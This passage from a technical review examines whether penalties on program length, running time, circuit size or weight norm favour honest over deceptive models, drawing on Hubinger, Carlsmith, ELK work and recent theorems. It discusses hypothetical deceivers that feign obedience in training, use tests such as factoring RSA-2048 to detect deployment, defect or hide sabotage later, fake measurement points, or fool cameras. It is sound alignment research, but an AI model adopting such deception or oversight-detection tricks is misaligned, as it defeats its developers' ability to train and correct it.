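He first modelled inner search as *dovetailing*, which runs many programs in parallel while adding new ones, much as FAST does. The balance between adding programs and running existing ones determines how the search trades program length against running time. Writing down a ratio of 50 to 99 takes about 11 more bits than writing down 1 to 2, though the two ratios are nearly equal. A tiny change in the inner search's preferences can therefore cause a large change in the number of bits needed to describe it. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022*, a review from December of that year, also reports that this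 discontinuity kept the model from yielding useful insight.

Lucassen then considered tree-shaped circuits, where each gate's output can go to only one place. Separate tasks can't share gates in such a circuit, so if the whole circuit is minimal, the part that solves each task should be minimal too. He sketched this argument but didn't prove it. The restriction can make circuits much larger, because a tree must recompute an intermediate result each time it needs it. For parity on 64 bits, joining 63 copies of the four-gate circuit described earlier takes 252 gates. Building the same function as a balanced tree of these circuits, with a fresh copy of every repeated part, takes 5,460. Lucassen thought the restriction probably prevents any useful generalisation.

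He also tried to make the penalty depend more on the computation used by the final policy. In the earlier example, 100,000 of the 100,001 runs serve only to test candidates. If developers supplied a tool that let the circuit test them with little computation, the penalty could fall mainly on the last run. But the circuit would still have to generate the candidates. If that became the largest remaining part of the computation, the penalty would favour policies that are easy to generate, which are again likely to be simple.

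Another proposal was to have the model write out its inner learner as a separate program, so that developers could measure the final policy directly. If the model receives the input first, it can use any amount of computation to work out the answer and then output a trivial program that prints that answer. If it doesn't receive the input, it can't tailor the learner to the task, which was the reason for searching.

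Penalizing circuit depth instead of size doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose one task needs a depth of 1,000 and the others need only 10. A depth penalty keeps the circuit for the hard task shallow, but the circuits for the other tasks could each use up to 990 extra layers without increasing the overall depth, and deceptive reasoning could fit in those layers.

The 2022 review proposes penalizing only the running time of the last inner program, the one that produces the answer. When there is no inner search, this penalty reduces to an ordinary speed prior. To find where the last program begins, the developers would train altered copies of the model to stop earlier and earlier, and look for the point where the output switches to the previous candidate's answer. Subtracting the running time up to that point from the total would give the last program's running time.

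The procedure would require many extra training runs for every adjustment to the original model, and it assumes that the inner programs run one after another. If they alternate, the last one has no single starting point. A deceptive program could also fake a starting point partway through its run, so that the developers would measure only its final part. The review suggests choosing the stopping times at random to expose this trick, but advises against a contest with a deceptive model even with theoretical guarantees.

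Training may also be unable to find exactly minimal circuits efficiently. According to the same review, an efficient method for finding the size of the smallest circuit for any yes-or-no problem would make private-key cryptography impossible. The review argues that, given an unproven conjecture about pseudorandom data, a training method that efficiently found minimal circuits for every task would do the same. The tasks that matter in practice might be easier, or training might find circuits that are only close to minimal. In the latter case, a guarantee against deception would require every deceptive circuit to be larger than the smallest honest one by more than training's margin of error.

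## Charging for both length and time: which program wins

A deceptive program can have a very simple goal, which makes it shorter than an honest program. But it also has to work out that obedience serves this goal, which makes it slower. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares three programs on length and running time and concludes that a suitable mix of penalties on the two would favour the honest one.

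The post distinguishes two ways training could produce a deceptive program. A program might pick up a wrong goal early on, then protect it by behaving well once it understands that it is in training. Or the preference for simplicity might itself favour a deceptive program, whatever happened earlier. The comparison concerns only this second kind of deception. If a penalty on running time prevented it, developers could concentrate on the early part of training, when the system doesn't yet understand its situation well enough to deceive anyone.

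### Three programs

All three programs contain a search routine, which compares possible actions and picks the one that best serves a given goal. They also contain the same knowledge, including some knowledge of the world outside training. They differ in where their goal comes from:

- The *honest program* stores a routine that identifies the training objective in its current environment. It then pursues that objective.
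- The *rederiving deceiver* stores only the simplest possible goal. It reasons that it can achieve this goal only by getting out of training, that it must therefore perform well, and that it needs to find out what counts as performing well. It repeats this reasoning every time it runs.
- The *checking deceiver* stores both the simple goal and the routine for identifying the training objective. It tests whether it is still in training, and pursues the training objective if it is and the simple goal if it isn't.

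The checking deceiver needs a test that developers can't easily fake. The post suggests looking for the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody was known to have factored. Developers who don't know the factors can't put them into a training environment.

| Program | Length, apart from the shared parts | Time, apart from choosing an action in the current environment |
|---|---|---|
| Honest program | Objective routine | Running the objective routine |
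| Rederiving deceiver | Simple goal, and code that links the current environment to the outside world | Linking the two, deriving the objective, and planning for the outside world |
| Checking deceiver | Objective routine, simple goal and test | Running the test and the objective routine |

The checking deceiver contains everything in the honest program plus a goal and a test, so it is longer and slower, and it loses under any prior that penalizes length, time or both. For an ideal learner the margin would be large, though the post calls it slight. If the goal and the test take up 100 bits, a length prior gives the honest program 2^100 times as much weight. A difference of 100 bits might be too small to affect what a real network with billions of parameters learns.

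The rederiving deceiver is always slower than the honest program, and it is shorter only if the objective routine takes more bits than the simple goal and the linking code together. That seems likely if the objective is to act on human values, but less likely for a language model that only has to predict the next piece of text. Carlsmith reports that Hubinger and others consider this prediction objective about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. If they are right, the deceiver would be little or no shorter than the honest program, and still slower.

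### The exchange rate

Suppose a prior charges one bit for each bit of program and r bits for each step of computation. If the rederiving deceiver saves Δℓ bits of length but takes Δt more steps, the honest program has the lower total cost when

r × Δt > Δℓ

The post expresses the same trade-off in units of time. It uses a function g to convert a length into the running time that the prior treats as equal. The honest program wins if g(length of the objective routine) is less than the time needed to derive the objective. (The post prints its inequality the other way round, but its definitions require this direction.)

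Which program wins depends heavily on the form of the penalty. In an invented example, the honest program runs for a million steps. Storing the training objective takes 2,000 more bits than storing the simple goal, but deriving it instead doubles the running time to two million steps. For the circuit, assume that each step takes one gate and each stored bit takes ten gates to use.

| Cost | Penalty for storing the objective | Penalty for deriving it | Cheaper program |
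|---|---|---|---|
| Kt cost | 2,000 bits | 1 bit | Deceiver |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 4,000 bits | 1 bit | Deceiver |
| One bit per 1,000 steps | 2,000 bits | 1,000 bits | Deceiver |
| One bit per 100 steps | 2,000 bits | 10,000 bits | Honest program |
| Circuit size | 20,000 gates | 1,000,000 gates | Honest program |

Kt adds only the logarithm of the running time to a program's length, so the deceiver wins by 1,999 bits. The honest program would win only if deriving the objective made the deceiver more than 2^2000 times slower. If the penalty is linear in running time instead, the two programs tie at one bit per 500 steps. This rate depends on the size of the computation. If the honest program ran for a billion steps and deriving the objective still doubled the time, they would tie at one bit per 500,000 steps.

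Circuit size gives a more general result when the derivation produces the same objective on every training input. By the deletion argument, a smaller circuit could then pursue that objective directly. If the objective varies between environments, the argument doesn't apply, and we have to compare the number of gates needed to identify the objective directly with the number needed to derive it. The argument also doesn't apply to a circuit that runs an inner search, as the previous section explained.

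### Storing a fact or deriving it again

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that, for most reasonable weightings of length against time, storing a fact adds less to a program's total penalty than deriving it again, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates along with the right one. The post presents this as a vague intuition for others to test.

Suppose a program omits a 20-bit fact and finds it by trying all 2^20 possibilities. If this makes the program about 2^20 times slower, it adds 20 bits to the Kt cost, the same number the program saved by omitting the fact. Blind search therefore has the same Kt cost as storing the fact, and any faster way to derive it has a lower one. A deceptive program that understands its developers would hardly guess their objective blindly, so the post's conclusion needs a much harsher penalty on time than Kt cost.

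The post also looks for evidence in chess software. Programmers keep finding better rules of thumb for chess programs, and an older program needs exponentially more computing power to make up for a few years of these improvements. This suggests that stored knowledge can replace a great deal of computation. But even 125 bytes of new rules is 1,000 bits, and under Kt those rules would have to make the program 2^1000 times faster to be worth storing. Programmers give running time far more weight than it has in Kt, but this doesn't show whether training does too.

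The exchange rate might also never settle. A search could find a faster search, which could find a still faster one, so deriving facts would keep taking less computation. The post argues that this is unlikely, because the outer training process could probably have found the same improvements with a little more effort. Its author also knows of no example in nature or human development.

One commenter argued that a capable deceiver would spend almost no extra time deriving the objective, because it has to understand its environment anyway. The author replied that an honest program could then use the same method, storing only a short instruction to work out what people want and do it. In a customer-service job, such a program sees that people want polite answers and provides them. A program that wants to make paperclips must first work out that it can't make many now, that it may be able to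 later, and that it should please its overseers in the meantime. The commenter thought "I want X" would still be the shorter goal.

This honest program changes the numbers in the example because both programs now derive the objective. The deceiver saves much less length than before, but it also does much less extra computation. Suppose the honest instruction is 50 bits longer than the simple goal, and the deceiver spends an extra 10,000 steps deciding to obey. Added to two million steps, those 10,000 raise the deceiver's Kt score by only about 0.007 bits, so it still wins. With a linear charge for time, the break-even rate is one bit per 200 steps.

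### Remembering the answer

The comparison assumes that the deceiver repeats its reasoning in every *episode*, a self-contained stretch of training such as one game or task. Hubinger objects in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a model with memory could derive the objective once and store it. After that, it would need extra time only to look the objective up.

In the first example, deriving the objective takes a million steps, or ten per episode when spread over 100,000 episodes. At one bit per 100 steps, spreading the work reduces the penalty from 10,000 bits to 0.1 bits, plus a little for the lookup, so the deceiver now wins easily. The post recommends that developers avoid memory that lasts from one episode to the next, because it might leave no effective penalty on time. One commenter suggested penalizing thinking time per chess move or per predicted word instead, but a program could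 still spread its derivation over many moves and remember the result.

It matters where the program stores its conclusion. Carlsmith points out that a conclusion stored in a network's parameters takes up space, much as a goal does. The deceiver would then store both the training objective and its own simple goal, so it would lose its advantage in length. Training might even preserve the stored conclusion and remove the goal that led to it. An external memory that doesn't count towards the program's length is more dangerous, because the deceiver can stay short and avoid most of the repeated computation.

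Some of a deceiver's reasoning is also harder to store. A conclusion such as "do well in training" stays the same from one episode to the next, but whether it is safe to defect now depends on the situation. Carlsmith therefore expects that a deceptive model might have to check this repeatedly.

### Models without a separate goal

All three programs use a search routine that accepts any goal. A commenter on the post doubted that training would produce such a routine, since nobody knows how to train general abilities without goals. Once the routine has a goal, it is also a goal-directed system itself, so in the commenter's view the post had explained one goal-directed system as another plus some extra code.

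The author replied that the programs were only simplified illustrations. The argument requires only that pursuing any goal takes some minimum amount of machinery, and that an honest and a deceptive program would both need it. If a goal instead consists of many rules of thumb mixed in with the search, it takes up more space, and the rederiving deceiver's goal would no longer be short. A model that had learned to pursue the training objective would also lack the rules of thumb for any other goal, so it would be unlikely to switch smoothly to one. The commenter replied that in the usual story, training replaces a simple system with a more intelligent one that has a strange goal and looks obedient, so the story involves no such switch.

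Carlsmith imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, while the other does it for a distant payment that will let him make paperclips. Carlsmith would expect the first to be better at it, because he has more tastes and habits suited to bricks. If the same were true of AI systems, training would favour models that care about the task itself. Carlsmith considers this speculative and gives it little weight, since people often work very well for purely practical reasons.

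The same commenter described a case that the comparison doesn't cover. An agent learns to guard diamonds, discovers that its developers judge it through cameras, and fools the cameras when it gets the chance. The post's author agreed that the argument doesn't apply, because this agent isn't secretly pursuing another goal. The honest program in the comparison also pursues only a goal that fits the training data, and that goal may fail elsewhere. A successful speed penalty would therefore exclude one kind of dangerous program and leave others.

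### Finding the right rate

Developers would have to find an exchange rate between length and time that favours honest programs without ruining performance. The post suggests measuring how long current models take to re-derive various facts, and says the answer is probably a fairly general property of systems that search. It also proposes giving a model very little thinking time at first and increasing it slowly until the model performs well. Honest programs should then succeed before the slower, deceptive ones have enough time to work.

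Hubinger is less confident. Many arguments for the approach begin by claiming that some speed prior would favour the honest program, which doesn't help developers much if they don't know which speed prior that is. The balance between length and time may also change as models grow. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger expects larger models to favour simpler algorithms, because more computation gives them longer to run. Hubinger still thinks a shift towards speed would probably make systems safer overall, though it might also make them less capable.

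### Carlsmith's estimate of the two costs

Carlsmith compares the penalties for length and time in large neural networks instead of short programs. He says simplicity can mean either the length of the code needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in an ordinary programming language or the number of parameters the network uses for that algorithm. He prefers to count parameters because a network has a limited number of them, and any it saves can improve its performance elsewhere.

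The argument for expecting deception, like Hubinger's argument about short programs, is that many simple goals would lead a model to pretend to be aligned during training, while few match what its developers want. *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* therefore describes deceptive models as simpler but slower than aligned ones.

Carlsmith grants that deceptive models may have simpler goals, but estimates that this saves only a tiny fraction of a model's parameters. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a model that fakes honesty also needs the concept, and so saves only the parameters needed to turn an existing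 concept into a goal.

Carlsmith estimates that smaller saving by imagining that the model keeps its concepts in a numbered list and that its goal is a number on the list. With 2^50 concepts, a number takes at most 50 bits. If each bit takes one parameter, choosing the simplest goal on the list saves at most about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion. He doesn't much trust this picture of a network, and expects a careful version of the argument to be hard to work out.

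Carlsmith also notes that if training strongly favours the simplest long-term goal and the path it takes doesn't matter, a model trained only to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen. He is sceptical of this strange prediction. Most accounts of deceptive AI describe goals with some connection to training, such as acquiring gold in general. But if familiarity makes a goal simpler for a network, it should also make the developers' objective simpler, which weakens the case for expecting deception.

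A deceptive model, however, has to do extra reasoning to decide to play along and to keep checking whether it can safely defect. Carlsmith thinks the decision may be easy but the checking could be hard. He compares it to planning a crime in a surveillance state where the police constantly set traps and control much of what people know. A model that checks too little may fall into a trap, but training will penalise one that checks too much, because it has less capacity left for its task. A model that sabotages its developers' work must also hide the sabotage, though it could choose to wait before starting.

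Carlsmith then compares the two effects, supposing that a network has 1,000 layers and performs fewer than 10,000 consecutive steps on each input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1 per cent of the available computation. By his larger estimate, a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001 per cent of the parameters. He concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the saving in parameters.

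This conclusion also depends on how parameters are weighted against computation. It would reverse if saving a given percentage of a network's parameters mattered more than 1,000 times as much in training as saving the same percentage of its computation. Kt cost weights length far more heavily than that. Ten extra steps in 10,000 add about 0.0014 bits, while even the smallest estimate of the saving in length is up to 50 bits. Carlsmith's comparison makes more sense if we think of parameters and computation as limited resources that the network could use to perform better. In that case, there is no reason to take the logarithm of one and not the other.

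He calls the calculation hazy and lists several complications. A network might reason about deception in parallel with its main task, without slowing that task. It might also reuse some of its layers or store earlier conclusions. The reasoning may need parameters, which would make a slower program more complex too. Training may also be too imprecise to select for differences as small as 0.1 per cent, since choices such as when to stop could easily matter more.

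The consideration Carlsmith takes most seriously is a loose *counting argument*. There are many ways for a deceptive model to get high reward, so without further evidence we should take seriously the possibility that training will produce one. He warns against confusing this with an argument from simplicity. A large group of programs can have a high total weight even if none of them is especially simple. He thinks the counting argument supports uncertainty about what training will produce rather than a confident prediction of deception.

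With an explicit length prior, we can calculate how much the checking deceivers gain from being numerous. Suppose each one consists of the honest program followed by a goal and a test, in a code where no complete goal or test is the beginning of another. A deceiver whose goal and test take ℓ bits has 2^(−ℓ) times the honest program's weight, so 100 bits give a factor of 2^(−100). Added up over all possible goals and tests, these factors come to at most one. Together, the checking deceivers built on one honest program can therefore nearly match its weight but can't exceed it, and a penalty on time reduces their share further. This limit doesn't apply to the rederiving deceivers, since they leave out the objective routine.

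### Getting a model to report what it knows

The same conflict between length and time appears in the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). Suppose a model predicts what a security camera will show. A thief has taken a diamond and left a convincing picture of it in front of the lens. A person watching the video would be fooled, but the model's internal state represents the theft. Developers want to train a *reporter*, an additional program that reads this internal state and answers questions truthfully.

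Two kinds of reporter could give the right answers in training:

- A *direct translator* finds out what the model itself represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A *human imitator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

Developers can only train the reporter on questions they can answer themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that when the questioner is right, a reporter that tells the truth gives the same answer as one that says what the questioner believes. Training therefore rewards both equally, and which one it finds depends on the prior.

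A length prior may well favour the imitator. The model's concepts might be very unlike human ones, so translating them could take a long program. The imitator can be short if the model already contains a detailed model of people, because the reporter only has to find and use it.

Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra hoped in their ELK report that a penalty on computation would favour the translator. They picture both the human's and the model's understanding as *Bayes nets*, networks of facts in which each fact changes the probability of others. The imitator has to work through the human's whole network to answer a single question, while the translator can look up an answer the model has already computed.

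They also saw that this hope could fail for a large enough model, because the imitator would then take less computation than the translator. The translator's computation grows with the size of the model's network, and a superhuman model could have a far larger network than any human. They replied that no realistic reporter can work through either network perfectly. A reporter's accuracy depends on how much computation it uses, and the translator starts with an advantage because it can reuse the model's own work.

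Accuracy matters because errors accumulate over the training data, while a prior penalizes length only once. Suppose the translator is 100,000 bits longer than the imitator, but the imitator needs 1,000 times as much computation. Kt complexity adds only about 10 bits for that computation, so the imitator wins by a wide margin. Now suppose a limit on computation forces the imitator to take shortcuts that make its answers slightly less accurate. If this adds an average of 0.02 bits to its loss on each of 10 million training questions, it loses 200,000 bits and the translator wins.

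The argument works only if the training questions are hard enough to cause such errors and the translator is the best use of the extra length. If 1,000 bits of shortcuts would make the imitator almost as accurate, training would select those over 100,000 bits of translation. Christiano, Xu and Cotra couldn't rule out a dataset that meets both conditions, and left the question open.

Hubinger considers the need for extra length the main weakness. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* he argues that a strong enough penalty on time favours a reporter that memorises the training answers. Preventing this requires a substantial penalty on length. That brings back the original problem, because the translator could be arbitrarily longer than the imitator. He had found many other penalties that help the translator more than the imitator, but none that work without a penalty on length. He therefore doesn't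 regard any of them as a full solution in the worst case.

### A better circuit prior for honest reporters

The ELK report also proposed penalising reporters that work with many different models. A translator works only with the model whose concepts it translates, while an imitator could work with almost any model that understands people. But an imitator can appear to work with only one model. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that tests whether it is reading a particular model and can give nonsense answers if it isn't.

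An even simpler trick is to store only the model's size. Under the report's original scoring rule, a reporter gets credit for the size of the smallest model it works with. An imitator that gives nonsense answers for every smaller model would get full credit, although it has learned almost nothing about the model it reports on.

The *circuit distillation prior*, a proposal from 2022, measures how much a reporter reveals about its model. It starts from the size of the reporter as a circuit. It then adds the information needed to pick out the actual model M from all the models with which the reporter would answer correctly. Its proponents approximate the total cost of a reporter f as

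cost(f) ≈ size(f) + size(M) − size of the smallest model that f works with

The middle term is the same for every reporter, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A translator needs all of M, because it relies on M for almost all the work of finding the answers. An imitator needs only the part of M that represents people. The table gives an invented example, in millions of gates, for a model with 1,000 million gates, 100 million of which represent people.

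| Reporter | Size of reporter | Smallest model it works with | Cost without the shared term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Human imitator | 300 | 100 | 200 |

An ordinary circuit-size penalty would favour the imitator by 800 million gates, but the new prior favours the translator by 100 million. The change helps the translator by 900 million gates, the size of the part of the model that doesn't represent people. This gain doesn't grow with the translator's size, so a translator of 1,300 million gates would still lose. The prior is therefore least useful when the model is small but its concepts are very hard to translate.

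Storing the model's size no longer helps an imitator, because a circuit's size gives very little information about which circuit it is. Checking individual gates doesn't help either. Each gate the imitator checks makes the smallest suitable model one gate larger, but it also makes the imitator at least one gate larger, so the two effects cancel. The code for comparing the gates and producing nonsense answers makes the imitator even larger.

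An imitator could still gain from a small test that identified the whole model without examining every gate. The proponents argue that such a test would need fewer gates than the model but a longer program, which they consider unlikely but can't rule out. Their argument assumes that training has already found the shortest model that predicts the data. If the test were a shorter program than that model, a program that searched for a circuit passing the test would be a shorter description of the same model, which contradicts the assumption.

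## What cost does a trained neural network minimise?

Gradient descent calculates neither program length nor circuit size. It lowers a network's error on the training data, and developers usually add *weight decay*, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. For a prior to predict what such training produces, three things must hold:

1. The network's architecture can express the program that the prior ranks as cheapest.
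2. The cost that training lowers rises and falls with the cost in the prior.
3. The approximations are small compared with the differences between the programs.

An architecture without loops can't express a program that has no fixed limit on repetitions. Even when the architecture can express a program, researchers still have to connect training to the prior. Some start from the *weight norm*, a measure of the overall size of a network's parameters, and others from *parameter volume*, the share of all parameter settings that compute a given function.

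### Small weights and small circuits

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates a weight norm to the size of Boolean circuits. He considers functions whose inputs and outputs are real numbers. A circuit works on binary digits, so it can only approximate such a function. Let C(f, ε) be the size of the smallest circuit that approximates f with a typical error of at most ε. More precision takes more gates, and Jacot measures how fast the number grows. For a chosen growth rate γ, the circuit norm M_γ(f) is the smallest number for which

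C(f, ε) ≤ (M_γ(f) / ε)^γ at every ε

If M is 2 and γ is 3, reaching an error of 0.1 takes at most 20³ = 8,000 gates, and reaching an error of 0.05 takes at most 64,000.

Finding the smallest circuit for a task normally seems to require trying nearly every circuit. Jacot's first result suggests that the search is easier when γ is greater than 2. The circuit norm of a sum of functions is then at most a constant times the sum of their norms, however many functions there are. This makes the set of functions with a small norm nearly *convex*, meaning that the average of two of its members has a norm that is not much larger. In a convex problem, a search that only moves downhill can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

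The threshold of 2 comes from random sampling, where averaging about 1/ε² samples gives an error of ε. Jacot therefore calls functions with γ above 2 "harder than Monte Carlo". He estimates that language models have a γ of about 18, based on published measurements of how they improve with more data.

On the network side, Jacot studies *residual networks*, in which each layer adds a correction to a list of numbers that it receives from the layer before:

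a_ℓ = a_(ℓ−1) + W_ℓ σ(V_ℓ a_(ℓ−1))

Here a_ℓ is the list after layer ℓ, W_ℓ and V_ℓ hold the layer's parameters, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The simplest version of his weight norm multiplies the size of each parameter by its influence on the output:

R_lin = the sum over all parameters of |parameter| × (typical change in the output per unit change in that parameter)

A network with a small R_lin can lose most of its connections without much harm. Suppose we delete connections at random, with a higher chance of deleting those that contribute little, and enlarge the rest to compensate. To a first approximation, keeping about (R_lin/ε)² connections is enough for an error of ε. If R_lin is 50 and ε is 0.1, that is 250,000 connections, whether the network began with a million or a trillion. A circuit can then carry out the remaining arithmetic.

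For the proof, Jacot replaces R_lin with a stricter measure, R. It weights a layer's parameters by the largest values that enter the layer and by a limit on how strongly the layer's output can affect the final result. He raises each layer's total to the power 2/3, adds the results and raises the sum to the power 3/2. The *ResNet norm* N_ω(f) is the smallest number for which, at every ε, some network approximates f to within ε and has

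R ≤ N_ω(f)^ω × ε^(1−ω)

The main theorem places this norm between two circuit norms. For any ω above 1 and any small positive δ,

M_(2ω+δ)(f) + H(f) ≲ N_ω(f) ≲ M′_(ω−δ)(f) + H′(f)

The sign ≲ omits constant factors, which depend on ω, δ and the number of inputs and outputs. M′ is a circuit norm that uses the worst error instead of the typical error and counts gates in a way that slightly favours shallow circuits. H and H′ are *Hölder norms*, which measure how abruptly a function changes. Jacot proves the left-hand inequality by deleting connections, and the right-hand one by building a network out of circuits, replacing AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum and NOT with a change of sign.

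The bound is loose, because a function whose circuits grow as ε^(−ω) has a small ResNet norm, but a small ResNet norm guarantees only circuits that grow roughly as ε^(−2ω). Minimising the norm could therefore produce a circuit whose size is roughly the square of the smallest one's. If the smallest has 1,000 gates, the guarantee allows about a million, before counting the hidden constants. In the earlier example of the deletion argument, a deceptive circuit of a million gates used 10,000 of them to decide whether to cooperate. Removing those gates saves only 1 per cent, so the bound is far too loose to show that minimising the norm would remove them.

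Jacot thinks the gap may be this wide only for functions whose best circuits pass through very irregular intermediate steps. He gets a better guarantee for functions built from smooth steps. If a step has d inputs and k derivatives, the best possible rate is d/k and the guaranteed rate is (d + 3)/k. With nine inputs and three derivatives, the two rates are 3 and 4, while squaring the circuit's size would give a rate of 6.

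The Hölder terms look more fundamental. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has a tiny circuit, but its Hölder norm is infinite, so its ResNet norm is too. The ResNet norm therefore penalises abrupt changes as well as circuit size.

Jacot presents the theorem as a first step towards proving that networks implicitly minimise circuit size. He does not show that ordinary training minimises this norm, and says the next step is to study how gradient descent moves. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared parameters and ignores how much each one affects the output, so it doesn't establish that training minimises the norm. R would be awkward as a training penalty because it is hard to differentiate. R_lin is easier to differentiate, but Jacot has only a heuristic argument connecting it to circuits. His early investigations suggest that the main difficulty will be proving that gradient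 descent escapes *saddles*, points where the slope is zero but some direction still leads down.

### Small weights and short programs

Jacot's networks have separate parameters for each layer. If a network instead applies the same parameters repeatedly, its weight norm can track program length. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves this for a looped version of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The network runs one block of parameters as many times as it needs, and gains one more position of working memory after each run. Every parameter is a multiple of a fixed step δ. For any function f that such a network can compute,

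the smallest possible sum of |parameter/δ|^p ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. Setting p to 2 gives the sum of squared weights that weight decay traditionally penalises.

The proof works by counting nonzero parameters. Each has a magnitude of at least δ and adds at least 1 to the sum, so a network with N of them has a sum of at least N. We can describe the network by listing where these parameters are, which takes about log₂ N bits for each, so a small sum implies a short program. For the other direction, Musat stores a program in the pattern of zero and nonzero parameters, again at about log₂ N bits per nonzero parameter.

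This count requires fixed precision. If parameters could be arbitrarily small, a network could replace one connection of weight 1 with ten duplicates of weight 0.1. The sum of squares would fall from 1 to 0.1, even though the network would have more connections.

The theorem doesn't settle close comparisons. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives a sum of about 50,000, while solving N log₂ N = 1,000,000 directly gives about 63,000, so the limiting formula is still inaccurate at this size. The proof also leaves out a term proportional to N. If that term came to 16 bits per parameter, a description of a million bits could correspond to only 32,000 parameters. A deceptive program 100 bits shorter than an honest one would have a sum only about five lower, which is far smaller than this uncertainty.

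Running time has no effect on Musat's sum, since a network that loops ten times can have the same parameters as one that loops a trillion times. The theorem therefore supports a length prior but not a speed prior. It also applies only to the *global optimum*, the network with the smallest sum among those that compute f, but training might stop at a network with a much larger sum.

Developers could also build program length into the training objective. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) develops the theory of such objectives for transformers. The aim is a measure of description length that, for large enough problems, compresses data about as well as the shortest program would. Musat contrasts this approach with his own result that the usual weight norm already favours short programs.

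### Why simple functions take up more parameter space

Parameter volume gives another reason to expect simple functions, even if nothing in training penalises large weights. Take a network with one input x and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = a₁ × max(w₁x, 0) + a₂ × max(w₂x, 0)

Suppose each of the four parameters can be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 81 settings. To compute max(x, 0), one neuron needs both its parameters set to 1, and the other must contribute nothing, which happens in the five of its nine settings where at least one parameter is 0. Either neuron can be the one that contributes nothing, so ten settings compute max(x, 0). Only two settings compute |x|, because it needs one neuron for positive inputs and the other for negative inputs.

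Suppose the training data are the pairs (2, 2) and (5, 5). Fourteen parameter settings fit them: the ten for max(x, 0), two for |x| and two for the function x. A learner that picked one of the fourteen at random would choose max(x, 0) with probability 10/14, about 71 per cent, and would then answer 0 for the input −3. Although this learner has no preference among settings, it favours max(x, 0) because the idle neuron's parameters are mostly free to vary.

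Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, turn this observation into a theorem. They study a learner called Guess and Check, which draws random parameters for a large network until the network classifies every training example correctly. They assume that some narrow network, the "teacher", would label all the data correctly. Nobody has to know the teacher, which only has to exist. If a random draw computes the same function as the teacher with probability p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's error rate is below ε after

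(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε examples

The learner draws about 1/p networks on average before it finds one equivalent to the teacher. In effect, it selects from a list of 1/p functions fixed in advance, so the counting argument used earlier for small circuits applies.

To bound p, take a network with 20 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and one output, where each parameter has four possible values, including zero. It has 21,000 parameters, or 42,000 bits. Suppose a teacher with five hidden neurons would suffice. A random network is sure to match it if:

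- five particular neurons have the teacher's incoming parameters, which fixes 5 × 20 = 100 values
- those five neurons also have the teacher's outgoing parameters, and the outgoing parameters of the other 995 are zero, which fixes 1,000 values

The remaining 19,900 parameters can take any values, so the probability is at least 4^(−1,100), or 2^(−2,200). A function that only one setting could compute, apart from reorderings of the 1,000 neurons, would have a probability of about 2^(−33,500). Guess and Check needs about 31,000 examples for an error rate of 5 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of failure. A bound based on all 42,000 bits would give about 580,000.

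In deeper networks, the neurons that copy the teacher must also ignore the surplus neurons in the layer before. With 1,000 neurons per layer in the large network and 50 in the teacher, this fixes about 50,000 parameters between two hidden layers. Buzaglo and his co-authors get a much better bound if every neuron also has an adjustable scale factor, as is common in practice. Setting that factor to zero switches off the whole neuron, so the number of fixed parameters falls to about 50 × 50 + 2 × 1,000 = 4,500.

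Buzaglo and colleagues also ask how small the teacher would have to be to explain the error rates of real image classifiers. For ResNet50, a standard network with an error rate of about 25 per cent on the ImageNet dataset, the teacher would need layers about 5 per cent as wide as ResNet50's, with about 159,000 parameters. Nobody has found such a teacher, and they point out that standard training might fail to find it even if it exists.

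The theorem concerns random draws, but developers train networks with gradient descent. Earlier experiments by Chiang and colleagues suggest the difference may not matter much, since randomly drawn networks that fit the data did as well on new examples as trained ones. These experiments used at most a few dozen training examples, because drawing a network that fits more would take too long. Several research groups have concluded from such evidence that the map from parameters to functions accounts for much of the preference for simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) takes its title from this idea.

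The volume argument counts parameters, and this count differs from the number of gates whenever a network reuses its parameters. An image network typically applies the same small filter at every position. The filter's parameters count once in the bound of Buzaglo and colleagues, although a circuit would need separate gates for each position. Parameter volume is therefore closer to a length prior, with the architecture as the programming language.

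Like the earlier guarantee for small circuits, their theorem limits errors only on inputs that resemble the training data.

### From parameter volume to program length

Real parameters vary continuously, so we have to measure the volume of parameter settings close to a solution. *Singular learning theory* studies how this volume shrinks as the allowed error gets smaller. In the simplest cases, the volume of settings with an error below ε is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the *learning coefficient*. The bound by Troiani and Murfet described earlier uses the same λ. A smaller λ means more volume near the solution.

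Suppose two parameters, w₁ and w₂, each lie between −1 and 1, and we want an error below one in a million. The answer depends on the form of the error:

- If the error is w₁² + w₂², both parameters must be close to zero. About one setting in 1.3 million qualifies, and λ is 1, half the number of parameters.
- If the error is w₁², the second parameter is free. One setting in 1,000 qualifies, and λ is 1/2.
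- If the error is (w₁w₂)², either parameter can be close to zero. About one setting in 126 qualifies. Here λ is also 1/2, but the volume gains an extra logarithmic factor.

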